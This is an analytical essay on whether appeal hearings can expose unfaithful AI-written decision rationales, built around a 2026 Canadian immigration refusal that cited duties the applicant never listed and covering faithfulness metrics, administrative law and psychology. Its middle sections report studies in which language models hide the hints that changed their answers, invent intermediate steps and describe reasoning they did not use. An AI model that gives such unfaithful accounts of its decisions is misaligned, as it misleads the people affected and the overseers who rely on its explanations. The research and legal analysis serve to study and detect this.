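# Adversarial appeal hearings as a test of whether AI decision rationales are faithful

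## How an AI-assisted refusal reaches an appeal, and what the appeal would have to show

Public bodies and insurers use artificial intelligence to sort applications, summarise files and draft letters. When they refuse someone, they usually give reasons, which the person can usually contest before an official, a tribunal or a court. The stated reasons for a decision are its rationale. A rationale is faithful if it names the considerations that produced the decision, and plausible if readers find it convincing. An unfaithful rationale can still be plausible. In an adversarial appeal, the refused person (the appellant) attacks the rationale and the body that made the decision (the decision-maker) defends it. Such appeals exist to correct wrong or unlawful decisions. A Canadian immigration case from early 2026 raises the question of whether they can also expose an unfaithful rationale, particularly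 one that an AI system wrote.

### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In late February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was working as a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University. IRCC refused her because, it said, her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The duties in the refusal letter included wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a newspaper column by a Canadian lawyer, reports that Adé had never done any of this work or listed it in her application.

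The Toronto Star broke the story on 24 March. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) retells it, though the article's own text contradicts the headline's description of Adé as Nigerian. The refusal letter ended with a disclaimer about generative AI, which produces new text or images from a prompt. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot summary by haroldbasset, quotes the Star's report that, according to the disclaimer, an officer had verified all generated content and the department had not used generative AI to make or recommend a decision. The Star believed this was the first time IRCC had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

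Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, concluded that software had "hallucinated", or made up, the duties, and said he would love to see what the officer had seen. IRCC replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. The accounts by Peoples Gazette and Powell end there, and neither includes an explanation from IRCC of where the robot panels came from.

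These facts have several possible explanations. An AI system may have summarised Adé's file and added duties that were not in it, and the officer may have trusted the summary. Or the officer may have misread the file, or confused it with somebody else's, without any AI involvement. A fixed rule may also have largely determined the refusal. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, takes the Star's report to mean that IRCC assessed Adé under a different code from the one she had given in the National Occupational Classification, the official list of occupations. The site concedes that it may lack some of the facts. If the file had the wrong code, a rule that duties must fit the occupation would lead to refusal whoever applied it, and the wrong code could have come from a typing error.

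Rules of this sort are common in immigration law. In the Federal Court's *Yin v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the applicant had to show work experience at or below the skill level of a job offer, but had submitted a letter describing many managerial duties from a higher level. The rule leaves little room for discretion, but there is more in deciding which duties a letter really describes.

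The causes can combine, and how they combine affects whether the stated reason is faithful. Suppose a model invented the duties, and the officer believed them and refused Adé because of them. The stated reason would be false about Adé but faithful to the decision. Now suppose the officer refused her for some other reason, or hardly looked at the file, and a program filled in the grounds afterwards. The same sentence in the letter would then be both false and unfaithful. Her employment records would prove the sentence false in either case, but they wouldn't show whether it was faithful.

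The department's denial doesn't settle much either, because it depends on what counts as part of a decision. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister dated about two weeks before the refusal, rules out generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". It also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's current uses. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published that month, classes creating summaries and documents as administrative work outside the decision-making process. Under that classification, an officer could rely entirely on a generated summary and the department could still say AI had no part in the decision. Neither document shows that this happened in Adé's case.

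Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors AI in immigration, objects to the classification. She told Mach (2026), in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, that if a tool presents information in a way that leads the officer to a different outcome, it is in effect making a recommendation. Another Canadian programme, the Temporary Foreign Worker Program, at least addresses this danger in its instructions. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for one of its tools describes an AI-generated report on each employer's file and requires officers to examine the underlying sources themselves before deciding. An officer who had done the equivalent for Adé would have compared the list of duties with her own documents and found no match. The assurance that an officer had verified the generated content therefore looks like the part of her letter most open to challenge.

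### Scoring systems and language models

"AI" in a case like this can refer to two kinds of system that fail differently and leave different traces. A scoring system takes a fixed list of facts about a case and turns them into a number or a category. In the simplest version each fact *x* has a weight *w*, and the system computes

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and compares S with a threshold. Officials may choose the weights, or a program may fit them to past decisions, which is machine learning. More elaborate systems replace the sum with something harder to read, such as a neural network. Even so, as long as nobody alters the system, the same facts normally give the same score, and anyone with access can change one fact, run the case again and see what happens. The score comes without reasons. Somebody has to supply those, for instance by attaching a stock sentence to whichever facts moved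 the score most, and a poor choice of sentences can make an entirely reproducible score misleading to the person who receives it.

Most of the automation that IRCC describes in public is of this older kind. In 2017 its senior management approved the use of AI models to generate "if-then" rules for visa processing, and according to the strategy the resulting automation has assessed more than seven million applications. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* distinguishes tools that run only on rules written by officers, such as the one that assigns study permit applications, from tools that also draw on analysis of past data, such as the one for overseas visitor visas. The tools approve parts of routine applications or route files to officers, and only officers can refuse an application. Because a "fixed rule" may have begun as a pattern that a model found in old decisions, rules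 and AI outputs are not clearly separate. Official descriptions of the tools sometimes conflict. Asked about stories like Adé's in April 2026, the government's representative told the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026) that AI sorted files and made no decisions, and a moment later that "they are not triaging people", although IRCC's own list has a section headed "Application triage tools".

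Developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing until it can assign a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next in any passage. To write a letter, the model picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times. If the passage includes the applicant's documents, they strongly influence the result, but no step checks a finished sentence against them, so the same process can produce both true and false sentences.

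Because the program usually picks its words with some randomness, the same prompt can also produce different letters. Zeynab Ziaie, a Toronto immigration lawyer quoted in Peoples Gazette, says one prompt might return a refusal or an acceptance. Operators can reduce the variation by fixing the random choices, but to reproduce a particular letter later, they would need to have kept the exact prompt, model version and settings.

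Suppose someone asks a language model both to decide a case *x* and to explain the decision. If the answer *a* comes first, the model draws *a* given *x*, and then draws the explanation *e* given both *x* and *a*. The explanation is a post-hoc rationale, written after the answer, so it cannot have caused the answer. It may still be faithful, since the features of the case that drove the answer are still available to the model. But once the answer is in the text, the model is likely to continue with a convincing defence of it, whatever produced the answer.

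If the explanation *e* comes first, the model samples it given the case *x*, then samples the answer *a* given both, so the written reasoning can influence the answer. This is a limited improvement, because the whole case is still an input to the answer. A detail the explanation never mentions, such as nationality, may have pushed both the reasoning and the answer in the same direction.

In administration, an officer or a score may also settle the outcome before a language model is told to write the letter. The model then contributes nothing to the decision, and its text can be faithful only by luck or because somebody gave it the real grounds. Reasons can also be drafted after the outcome without generative AI. Chinook, a processing tool that IRCC says contains no AI, gives officers pre-generated reasons for refusal that they can tailor to the applicant, according to a 2024 ruling quoted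 in Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The disclaimer in Adé's letter is compatible with both a summary generated before the decision and wording generated after it.

### Three routes of contest

A person can challenge a refusal in three main ways, which differ in who examines the case and what they look for.

Internal reconsideration, the cheapest route and the one Vukelic used, asks the same department to look at the application again. *Applicant Case Summaries 2024* includes a 2023 ruling, *Wophill*, in which a Federal Court judge explained that an officer first decides whether to reopen the file and only then reconsiders the application. The applicant can send new evidence, as Jennifer Wophill did, without success. If the department reopens the file, it focuses on whether the person qualifies. It can correct a mistake without finding out how the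 mistake arose, so Adé could receive permanent residence while the source of the robot panels remains unknown.

A merits appeal goes to a new body, which decides the case afresh and may replace the decision. It can usually hear witnesses and receive documents that the first decision-maker never had. In Canadian immigration law, only some people have this right. The lawyer for the successful party in *Pepa*, a Supreme Court case, said the ruling secured a "fulsome legal and equitable right of appeal" for people who held a permanent resident visa when they arrived (Canadian Lawyer, *Foreign nationals can seek immigration appeals if they had valid visas*). Adé was in a different position, for which Powell lists reconsideration and judicial review as the remedies. A merits appeal offers the best conditions for questioning witnesses, but the tribunal has to decide the right outcome. An appellant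 can win because better evidence has made the original rationale irrelevant, without the tribunal ever examining it.

In judicial review, a court checks whether the decision was lawful. The rationale is central here because the court asks whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair, and usually answers from the record (the documents and reasons that were before the decision-maker). A refusal that rests on facts found nowhere in the file is an obvious candidate to be set aside. If the court sets the refusal aside, it normally sends the case back for someone else to decide. The court does not ordinarily investigate the software. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, observes that Canadian judges review the legality of the decision and expect applicants to show that a tool affected its fairness or reasonableness, which applicants often lack the information to do.

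*Horvath v. Canada*, a Federal Court ruling of 3 November 2026, shows how far such a challenge can go and where it tends to stop. A refugee tribunal had stripped a man of his status, relying on a nonexistent quotation from an earlier Federal Court judgment for a question that the judge in *Horvath* called pivotal. According to *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026), the judge found it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come into being and returned the case to the tribunal. The man's own lawyer suspected carelessness and did not believe that AI was involved. The challenge exposed a false reason and got the man a new decision, but nobody established how the tribunal member had produced the old one.

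Some steps fall outside all three routes. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says that applicants have no formal way to challenge how an automated tool classified their file, and that the records they can obtain include no simple note of whether a tool classified it. They can contest only the refusal that followed.

### The argument to be tested

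To expose an unfaithful rationale, an appeal therefore has to do more than any of these routes requires. It has to produce evidence about how the decision was made, and someone has to be able to judge that evidence. The argument that an adversarial contest can do this rests on four premises.

1. **A stated reason has consequences that someone can check.** If IRCC refused Adé because of her duties, then the same application with the duties corrected should fare differently. Changing one fact, running the system again and comparing the result with what the rationale implies is a counterfactual test.

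2. **Answers under questioning carry information about how the decision was made.** An officer who had read Adé's documents could point to the page where the wiring appeared, or admit that there was none. The premise also has to hold for an AI system that answers questions about its own output, which is a much less familiar kind of witness.

3. **A judge who knows less than the system can tell which side is right.** Tribunal members are seldom experts in machine learning, and they have not seen the many other cases that the system has processed. The premise is that argument between two opposed parties makes up for this.

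4. **The appellant can reach the evidence needed.** IRCC now sends the officer's decision notes with refusal letters, according to IRCC's *Transparency* page. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) reports that when people ask for their whole electronic file, the department's policy is to process only a "Short Form" of it, which leaves out the section recording the file's history.

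If all four hold, a contest can expose an unfaithful rationale. They are not equally important, because counterfactual tests and questioning are two ways of getting evidence, and an appellant might need only one of them. But without access to the system or its records, both may be impossible, and even good evidence will not help the appellant if the judge cannot assess it. Surviving a contest also does not prove that a rationale is faithful, because the appellant may not have thought of the right question.

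## What makes a stated reason faithful

To show that a rationale is unfaithful, appellants need a definition of faithfulness that they can apply to a single refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a system's output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads the explanation for a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the program's actual reasoning. They concede that their field had no standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is, so researchers tested whichever property seemed important to them.

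That research has produced two working versions of the definition. One concerns what caused the decision, and the other concerns what the rationale lets an outsider predict. In an invented case that helps compare them, a home insurer refuses a claim for water damage, and its letter gives one reason, that the policyholder reported the damage after the 30-day limit. The insurer's software also adds points for postcodes with a history of fraud, but the letter leaves this out.

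### Cause and prediction

Under the causal version, a rationale is faithful if removing the consideration it names would have changed the decision. Write D(x) for the decision on case *x*, and x − r for the same case without the consideration *r*. Lateness made a difference if

D(x − r) ≠ D(x),

that is, if the insurer would have paid an otherwise identical claim that arrived on time. This isn't enough on its own, because a rationale can name one real cause and omit a larger one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, therefore set several conditions. Each stated step must matter to the conclusion, so a step that could be swapped for its opposite without any effect doesn't belong. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps and not on some ulterior factor. The explanation must also disclose every factor that was critical to the result. They add a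 condition of sound reasoning but don't hold to it strictly, since a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately. An insurer that miscounts the days and refuses the claim as late has done the same.

A disclosure can be complete without including every calculation. Barez and colleagues accept a simplified account if it gets the important causes right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation loses information. They don't expect anyone to find a strictly faithful one, so they propose measuring faithfulness by degree. For an appeal, a reasonable threshold is to count a stated reason as unfaithful if it omits a consideration without which the insurer would have paid.

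Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the predictive version, in which a faithful explanation helps an observer foresee the system's decisions in similar cases. They show the observer, itself a language model, a case, the answer that the system gave and a second case that differs slightly. The observer guesses how the system will decide the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the score is

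G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If observers go from 70% to 79% correct, G is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. A perfect explanation scores 1, a useless one 0 and a misleading one less than 0.

In one of their examples of an unfaithful reason, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the vehicle continue, and said its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the vehicle swerve, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the vehicle continue.

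The two versions can give different results. Suppose people in the flagged postcodes also tend to report damage late, perhaps because their landlords are slow to respond. An observer who believed lateness was the reason would predict many of the insurer's decisions correctly, even if lateness had caused none of them. The score also depends on who does the predicting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test with human users as well as AI judges, and treats such predictability as a special case of faithfulness. The causal version is closer to what an appellant alleges, but the predictive version is easier to apply to a closed system because the observer only needs to see decisions.

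### Plausible, correct, sincere, consistent

Reading a rationale carefully doesn't reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a test because people who understood the system well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need one. Usefulness doesn't reveal faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlighted words had influenced the answers. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly measures usefulness separately from both plausibility and faithfulness.

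A faithful rationale can accompany a wrong decision, as with the insurer that miscounts the days. Barez and colleagues describe the reverse, a model that gets the right answer but gives an unfaithful rationale. While working out the perimeter of a triangle, the model miscalculates the longest side as 16, then a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. The written steps would not have led to the right answer, so the model must have reached it through some computation it didn't write down.

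A stated reason is sincere if the writer believes it. A claims handler who has never heard of the postcode points can sincerely write that lateness was the reason. An appellant can therefore prove that a rationale is unfaithful without proving that anybody lied, and an honest witness may defend an unfaithful rationale.

Checking stated reasons for consistency is mainly useful for finding unfaithful ones. If the insurer gives quite different reasons for two nearly identical refusals, at least one of those reasons is suspect. But an insurer that cites lateness in every refusal is consistent even if its software refuses claims on other grounds. Legal adequacy is a separate matter, and administrative law determines whether a decision-maker must give its real reasons or only good ones.

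Whether the decision-maker wrote the rationale before or after deciding also matters less than one might expect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares the two orders in eight models that answer questions about pictures. Explanations written after the answer were more likely than reasoning written before it to mention the objects that had influenced the answer. The result comes from photographs, though, and may not apply to claim files.

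### Reasons that are hard to classify

Suppose an insurer's software refuses any claim that scores 10 points or more. In one design, a flagged postcode adds 10 points and late reporting adds none. In another, each adds 10. Both designs refuse a policyholder who reported late from a flagged postcode, and each time the insurer gives lateness as the reason. Under the first design, the reason is true, since she did report late, but her lateness did not contribute to the refusal. Under the second, her lateness would have been enough by itself for the software to refuse the claim.

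Removing the postcode distinguishes the two designs, because the score falls to 0 under the first and stays at 10 under the second. Removing lateness leaves the score at 10 under both, so the insurer still refuses the claim. When two reasons are each sufficient, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the simple causal formula wrongly implies that neither caused the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption responsible, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. A better formula tests whether the reason makes a difference when any other sufficient reason is absent. Lateness passes this test under the second design and fails it under the first. The rationale in the second design is still incomplete, so a policyholder who proved that she had reported on time could face a second refusal on a ground she had never heard of.

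Boilerplate is a different problem. The insurer might write only that the claim did not meet the terms of the policy. This fits every refusal, so it can hardly be false, and it passes the causal test trivially, because a claim that met the terms would have succeeded. But its predictive score, G, is 0, because it adds nothing for an observer who already knows that the claim failed. A letter that lists everything in the file is harder to catch. It passes any check that looks only for a mention of the decisive fact, a loophole that *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* also acknowledges.

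In some offices one model decides and another drafts the decision letter. Jacovi and Goldberg use a separate text generator as their example of a system whose explanations may be plausible but aren't guaranteed to be faithful, because developers train it on explanations supplied by people. Mayne and colleagues compared models' own explanations with those from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations consistently helped observers more, even when the other model was stronger.

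Faithfulness is hardest to judge when an officer relies on an AI summary, because the stated reason could be compared with either the officer's thinking or the process that produced the summary. If a summary invented the robot panels in Kémy Adé's file and her officer believed it, the rationale is faithful to the officer's thinking but leaves out the source of the mistake. If the decision-maker includes its AI systems, the rationale also leaves out part of how the decision was made. The causal test has to be applied to the summary in this case. The wiring was never in Adé's application, but removing it from the summary might have reversed the decision. Omissions are a worse problem because the officer doesn't notice them. If a summary leaves out a reference letter and the officer refuses for lack of evidence, the officer can't cite the omission as a cause.

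### Why winning the appeal leaves the question open

A decision can be right or wrong whether or not its stated rationale is faithful. In each cell of this table, the insurer sends the same letter, citing late reporting as its reason.

| | Faithful rationale | Unfaithful rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Right decision** | She reported late, and the insurer refused her for that. | She reported late, but the insurer refused her because of her postcode. |
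| **Wrong decision** | She reported on time, but a clerk misread the date and refused her as late. | She reported on time, and the insurer refused her because of her postcode. |

An appeal against the decision establishes which row the case belongs in, but not what caused the decision. A dated email showing that the policyholder reported on time would win her appeal in both cells of the bottom row. Like Adé's employment records, it would refute the letter without identifying the cause. If she did report late, she loses in both cells of the top row, and the insurer's rationale then looks more trustworthy than before, even if the postcode caused the decision.

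The row could still be a clue to the column if unfaithful rationales usually went with wrong decisions. Let U stand for an unfaithful rationale and W for a wrong decision. By Bayes' rule,

P(U | W) = P(U) × P(W | U) / P(W).

If decisions with unfaithful rationales are wrong just as often as decisions in general, the last fraction equals 1, and learning that a decision was wrong doesn't change the probability that its rationale was unfaithful. This may be close to true for language models. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistently clear link between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct, across models and datasets. Unfaithful reasoning did tend to accompany greater uncertainty about the answer (rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80). If refusals follow the same pattern, unfaithful rationales will be most common in borderline cases, where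 a tribunal could reasonably decide either way and an outsider learns least from the result of an appeal.

### How often AI rationales are unfaithful

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours an option it didn't choose, such as a remark that a professor prefers that option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, acknowledges the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of switches in which it does.

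Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are now obsolete. As Barez and colleagues recount, they arranged the example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models followed this pattern even when it led to wrong answers, which they then defended in detail on other grounds. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

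In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

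Young then ran 12 openly available models on 498 questions, each once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints in which the user suggested an answer, but only 35.5% of those in which the model appeared to have given the hinted answer earlier. In a benefits office, the nearest equivalent of an earlier answer would be a previous refusal or a risk flag in the file.

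Young's most telling result for refusal letters is that a keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only about 28.6% of the answers addressed to the user. Applicants normally receive something like the answer. Keywords are crude evidence, since a long chain of thought has more room for a passing mention, but the gap is wide. Young also cites tests by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, the influences least likely to be mentioned are those that lead to right answers, and an appeal against a right answer will normally fail.

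*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes another experiment, in which thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" were inserted directly into models' chains of thought to measure how often the models disclosed them. The models largely followed the inserted thoughts. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed extreme thoughts in 5.1% of cases and plausible ones in 35.3%. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the rates were 1.0% and 14.2%.

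Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text can't report everything that happens in a large network, and that omitting a hint may make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result, finding that at least 80% of the chains of thought from three small models failed to mention the hint. They then replaced those chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the written reasoning had influenced some answers even though it omitted the hint.

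They also sampled many explanations for the same question, reasoning that if a model left out the hint only for brevity, it would mention it in some of the samples. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90%, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was a black square beside an option or a line of metadata, extra attempts made little difference. The objection that explanations are merely compressed therefore holds better for some influences than for others. It also does little to help an appellant, who gets only one letter, which may omit the consideration that decided the case.

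Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints from the user, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mayne and colleagues add that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models fall for fewer hints. Recent models still follow hints, though less readily when the hint is wrong.

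A few studies look inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced the internal components that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another used something like a memorised table to find the last digit, and the model combined the two to reach 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to add in one way and learns to explain addition from explanations that people have written, so the mismatch doesn't require a motive to deceive. In another of their examples, which Barez and colleagues also discuss, a user suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and the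 model worked backwards from the suggestion and made up an intermediate value that would produce it.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studies a task closer to adjudication, in which five small open language models, acting as judges, each compared two summaries of a document and justified their choice. In most tests the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to older software. They removed the labels, swapped them, or replaced them with a meaningless badge. Under ordinary instructions, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the researchers corrected swapped labels. They changed 5% to 22% when they had to write down their evidence before scoring and could not then alter it.

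The judges' explanations changed with the labels even when their verdicts stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues put the average change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is surprisingly high, because under their formula it implies that explanations of the same verdict on the same texts were closer to opposites than to paraphrases. They offer the measure only for comparisons. Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards whatever the labels suggested in about 43% of cases, compared with 10% or fewer for three of the other models. The study covers only summaries and reports no margins of error. Still, if a model can justify one verdict in several ways depending on an irrelevant label, its stated justification is weak evidence of what produced the verdict.

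The most favourable results come from Mayne and colleagues' predictive score. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Every model's explanations helped observers, with G between 0.11 and 0.37, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers, and the share was still around 6% to 9% for the leading models. In the income cases, explanations were most likely to mislead when the person's education or occupation changed, and no more likely than usual when sex, race or age did. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, rather than hiding prejudice. Results for loan decisions are less reassuring. *Biases in the Blind Spot*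 (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that when a sentence about religion flipped Claude Sonnet 4's decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

These figures can't be averaged into a rate for refusal letters. Hint experiments count only cases in which a hidden influence changed the answer, so they measure how often a model discloses such an influence, not how often one is present. An insurer's files might contain many such influences or hardly any. The experiments do show that fluent, relevant explanations often omit a decisive factor, and that how often they do so depends heavily on the model, the factor and which text is read.

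### People who misreport their own reasons

Human decision-makers have a similar weakness. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all rejected the idea when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer plausible causes for their choices rather than observing the actual ones.

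Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005, reporting an effect they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the substituted face had.

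These participants had no reason to deceive anyone, and they were explaining choices they had made moments earlier. An officer who answers questions months later, after hundreds of other files, remembers less. But choosing between stockings or faces is a matter of taste, and an officer who works through written criteria and keeps notes has a more reliable basis for explaining the decision.

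## What administrative law requires of reasons

Officials misremembered and embellished their reasons long before they used software, and judges have had to decide how far to look behind what officials write. The rules they developed are part of administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Private insurers are subject mainly to contract and insurance law, although European data-protection law binds both them and public bodies. Most of the administrative-law rules test whether a decision-maker gave adequate reasons at the right time, and only a few test whether the reasons were true.

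### What the duty to give reasons is for

In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, which concerned a trial judge's reasons, the English Court of Appeal based the duty to give them on two grounds. Fairness requires that the losing side know why it lost, and having to write reasons "concentrates the mind", so the decision is more likely to rest on the evidence. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), quote the ruling and add other grounds. Reasons help outsiders detect bias and help courts check that an official stayed within the law. Giving reasons also treats the person affected as someone who can understand and answer an argument.

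Countries differ in how widely they impose a duty to give reasons. Danish and German statutes require reasons for administrative decisions in general, while French law requires them for particular kinds of decision. English common law imposes no general duty, but statutes often require reasons. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court also held that officials must give reasons where courts need them to scrutinise a decision.

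An unfaithful rationale serves some of these purposes and defeats others. A court can check whether the grounds in a letter would justify a refusal even if it doesn't know whether they caused it. But the applicant doesn't learn why she lost, and she may use her appeal or her next application to answer a ground that played no part in the decision. AI drafting also weakens the effect that having to give reasons has on the official's thinking. An official who can't justify a refusal in writing may reconsider it. A language model can nearly always produce a justification, so the official rarely faces that difficulty, even when the letter happens to give the real grounds.

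### Reasons supplied later

The leading American rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission would not let those shares convert into stock in the new company like the others, saying it was applying principles courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust. The Court found that courts had laid down no such principle. The Commission then offered a better argument, that long experience had taught it how much power managers hold during a reorganisation. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when making the order.

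The Court adopted the *Chenery* rule to divide power between agencies and courts, not to catch dishonest officials, so any protection against made-up reasons is a side effect. The Court pointed out that an appeal court upholds a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, since sending the case back would be wasteful. An agency is different because Congress has entrusted certain judgments to it alone, and a court that supplied a new ground would be making the judgment itself. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Court also treats legislatures more generously than agencies, regularly upholding statutes on grounds that Congress never stated.

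Later cases gave that side effect more weight. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without formal findings, and officials explained the choice in affidavits after opponents sued. The US Supreme Court dismissed the affidavits as "post hoc" rationalisations. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court reviewed the decision to end DACA, a programme that shielded people who had come to the United States as children from deportation. The only reason the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, gave in 2017 was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in her explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, added that the programme was legally doubtful and bad policy.

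The Court would not consider the additions. It wrote that confining agencies to the reasons they gave at the time gives people confidence that those reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and spares litigants from chasing "a moving target". Because "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", it made no difference that an official rather than a lawyer had supplied the new reasons.

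English courts are more willing to consider later evidence. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995), the council refused emergency housing to an applicant who had moved from Greece, after nobody there answered its requests for corroboration. Once the case reached court, the council submitted an affidavit stating that its true reason was different, namely that the applicant still had accommodation in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council change its reasons. Under the test quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013), later evidence may explain the original reasons and, exceptionally, correct or add to them, but its function should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

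In its affidavit in *Ermakov*, the council in effect admitted that its refusal letter was unfaithful. The court did not need to investigate whether it was. It held the council to the reasons in the letter and did not let it rely on the affidavit, which might otherwise have saved the refusal.

The same rule can exclude accurate evidence about how a decision was made. UK Human Rights Blog describes a planning case in which the judge accepted evidence of what had happened at a committee meeting. The evidence suggested that the council's formal reasons were wrong about whether a proposal complied with a local policy. The Court of Appeal held that the judge should have disregarded it and relied on the official records. CASCAIDr's *Northamptonshire County Council, ex parte W* (2017), a note by a social-care advice organisation, describes a 1998 ruling which implies that a court does not have to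 admit reasons given later, even if it is confident that they were the original ones, although the court in that case did admit them.

Under English law, courts can consider directly whether reasons are faithful. In *Nash* (2001), Mr Justice Stanley Burnton listed matters for a court to consider before it accepts later reasons, including whether they were clearly the original reasons and whether there is a real risk that somebody composed them afterwards to support the decision. Solicitors Journal's *Loud and clear* reports a case in which a judge applied this guidance and let a council rely on amplified reasons for a licensing decision. In a 2020 ruling published by the National Archives, the Upper Tribunal recognised four situations where officials may rely on supplementary reasons, including when they explain the earlier reasons and when they make a fresh decision.

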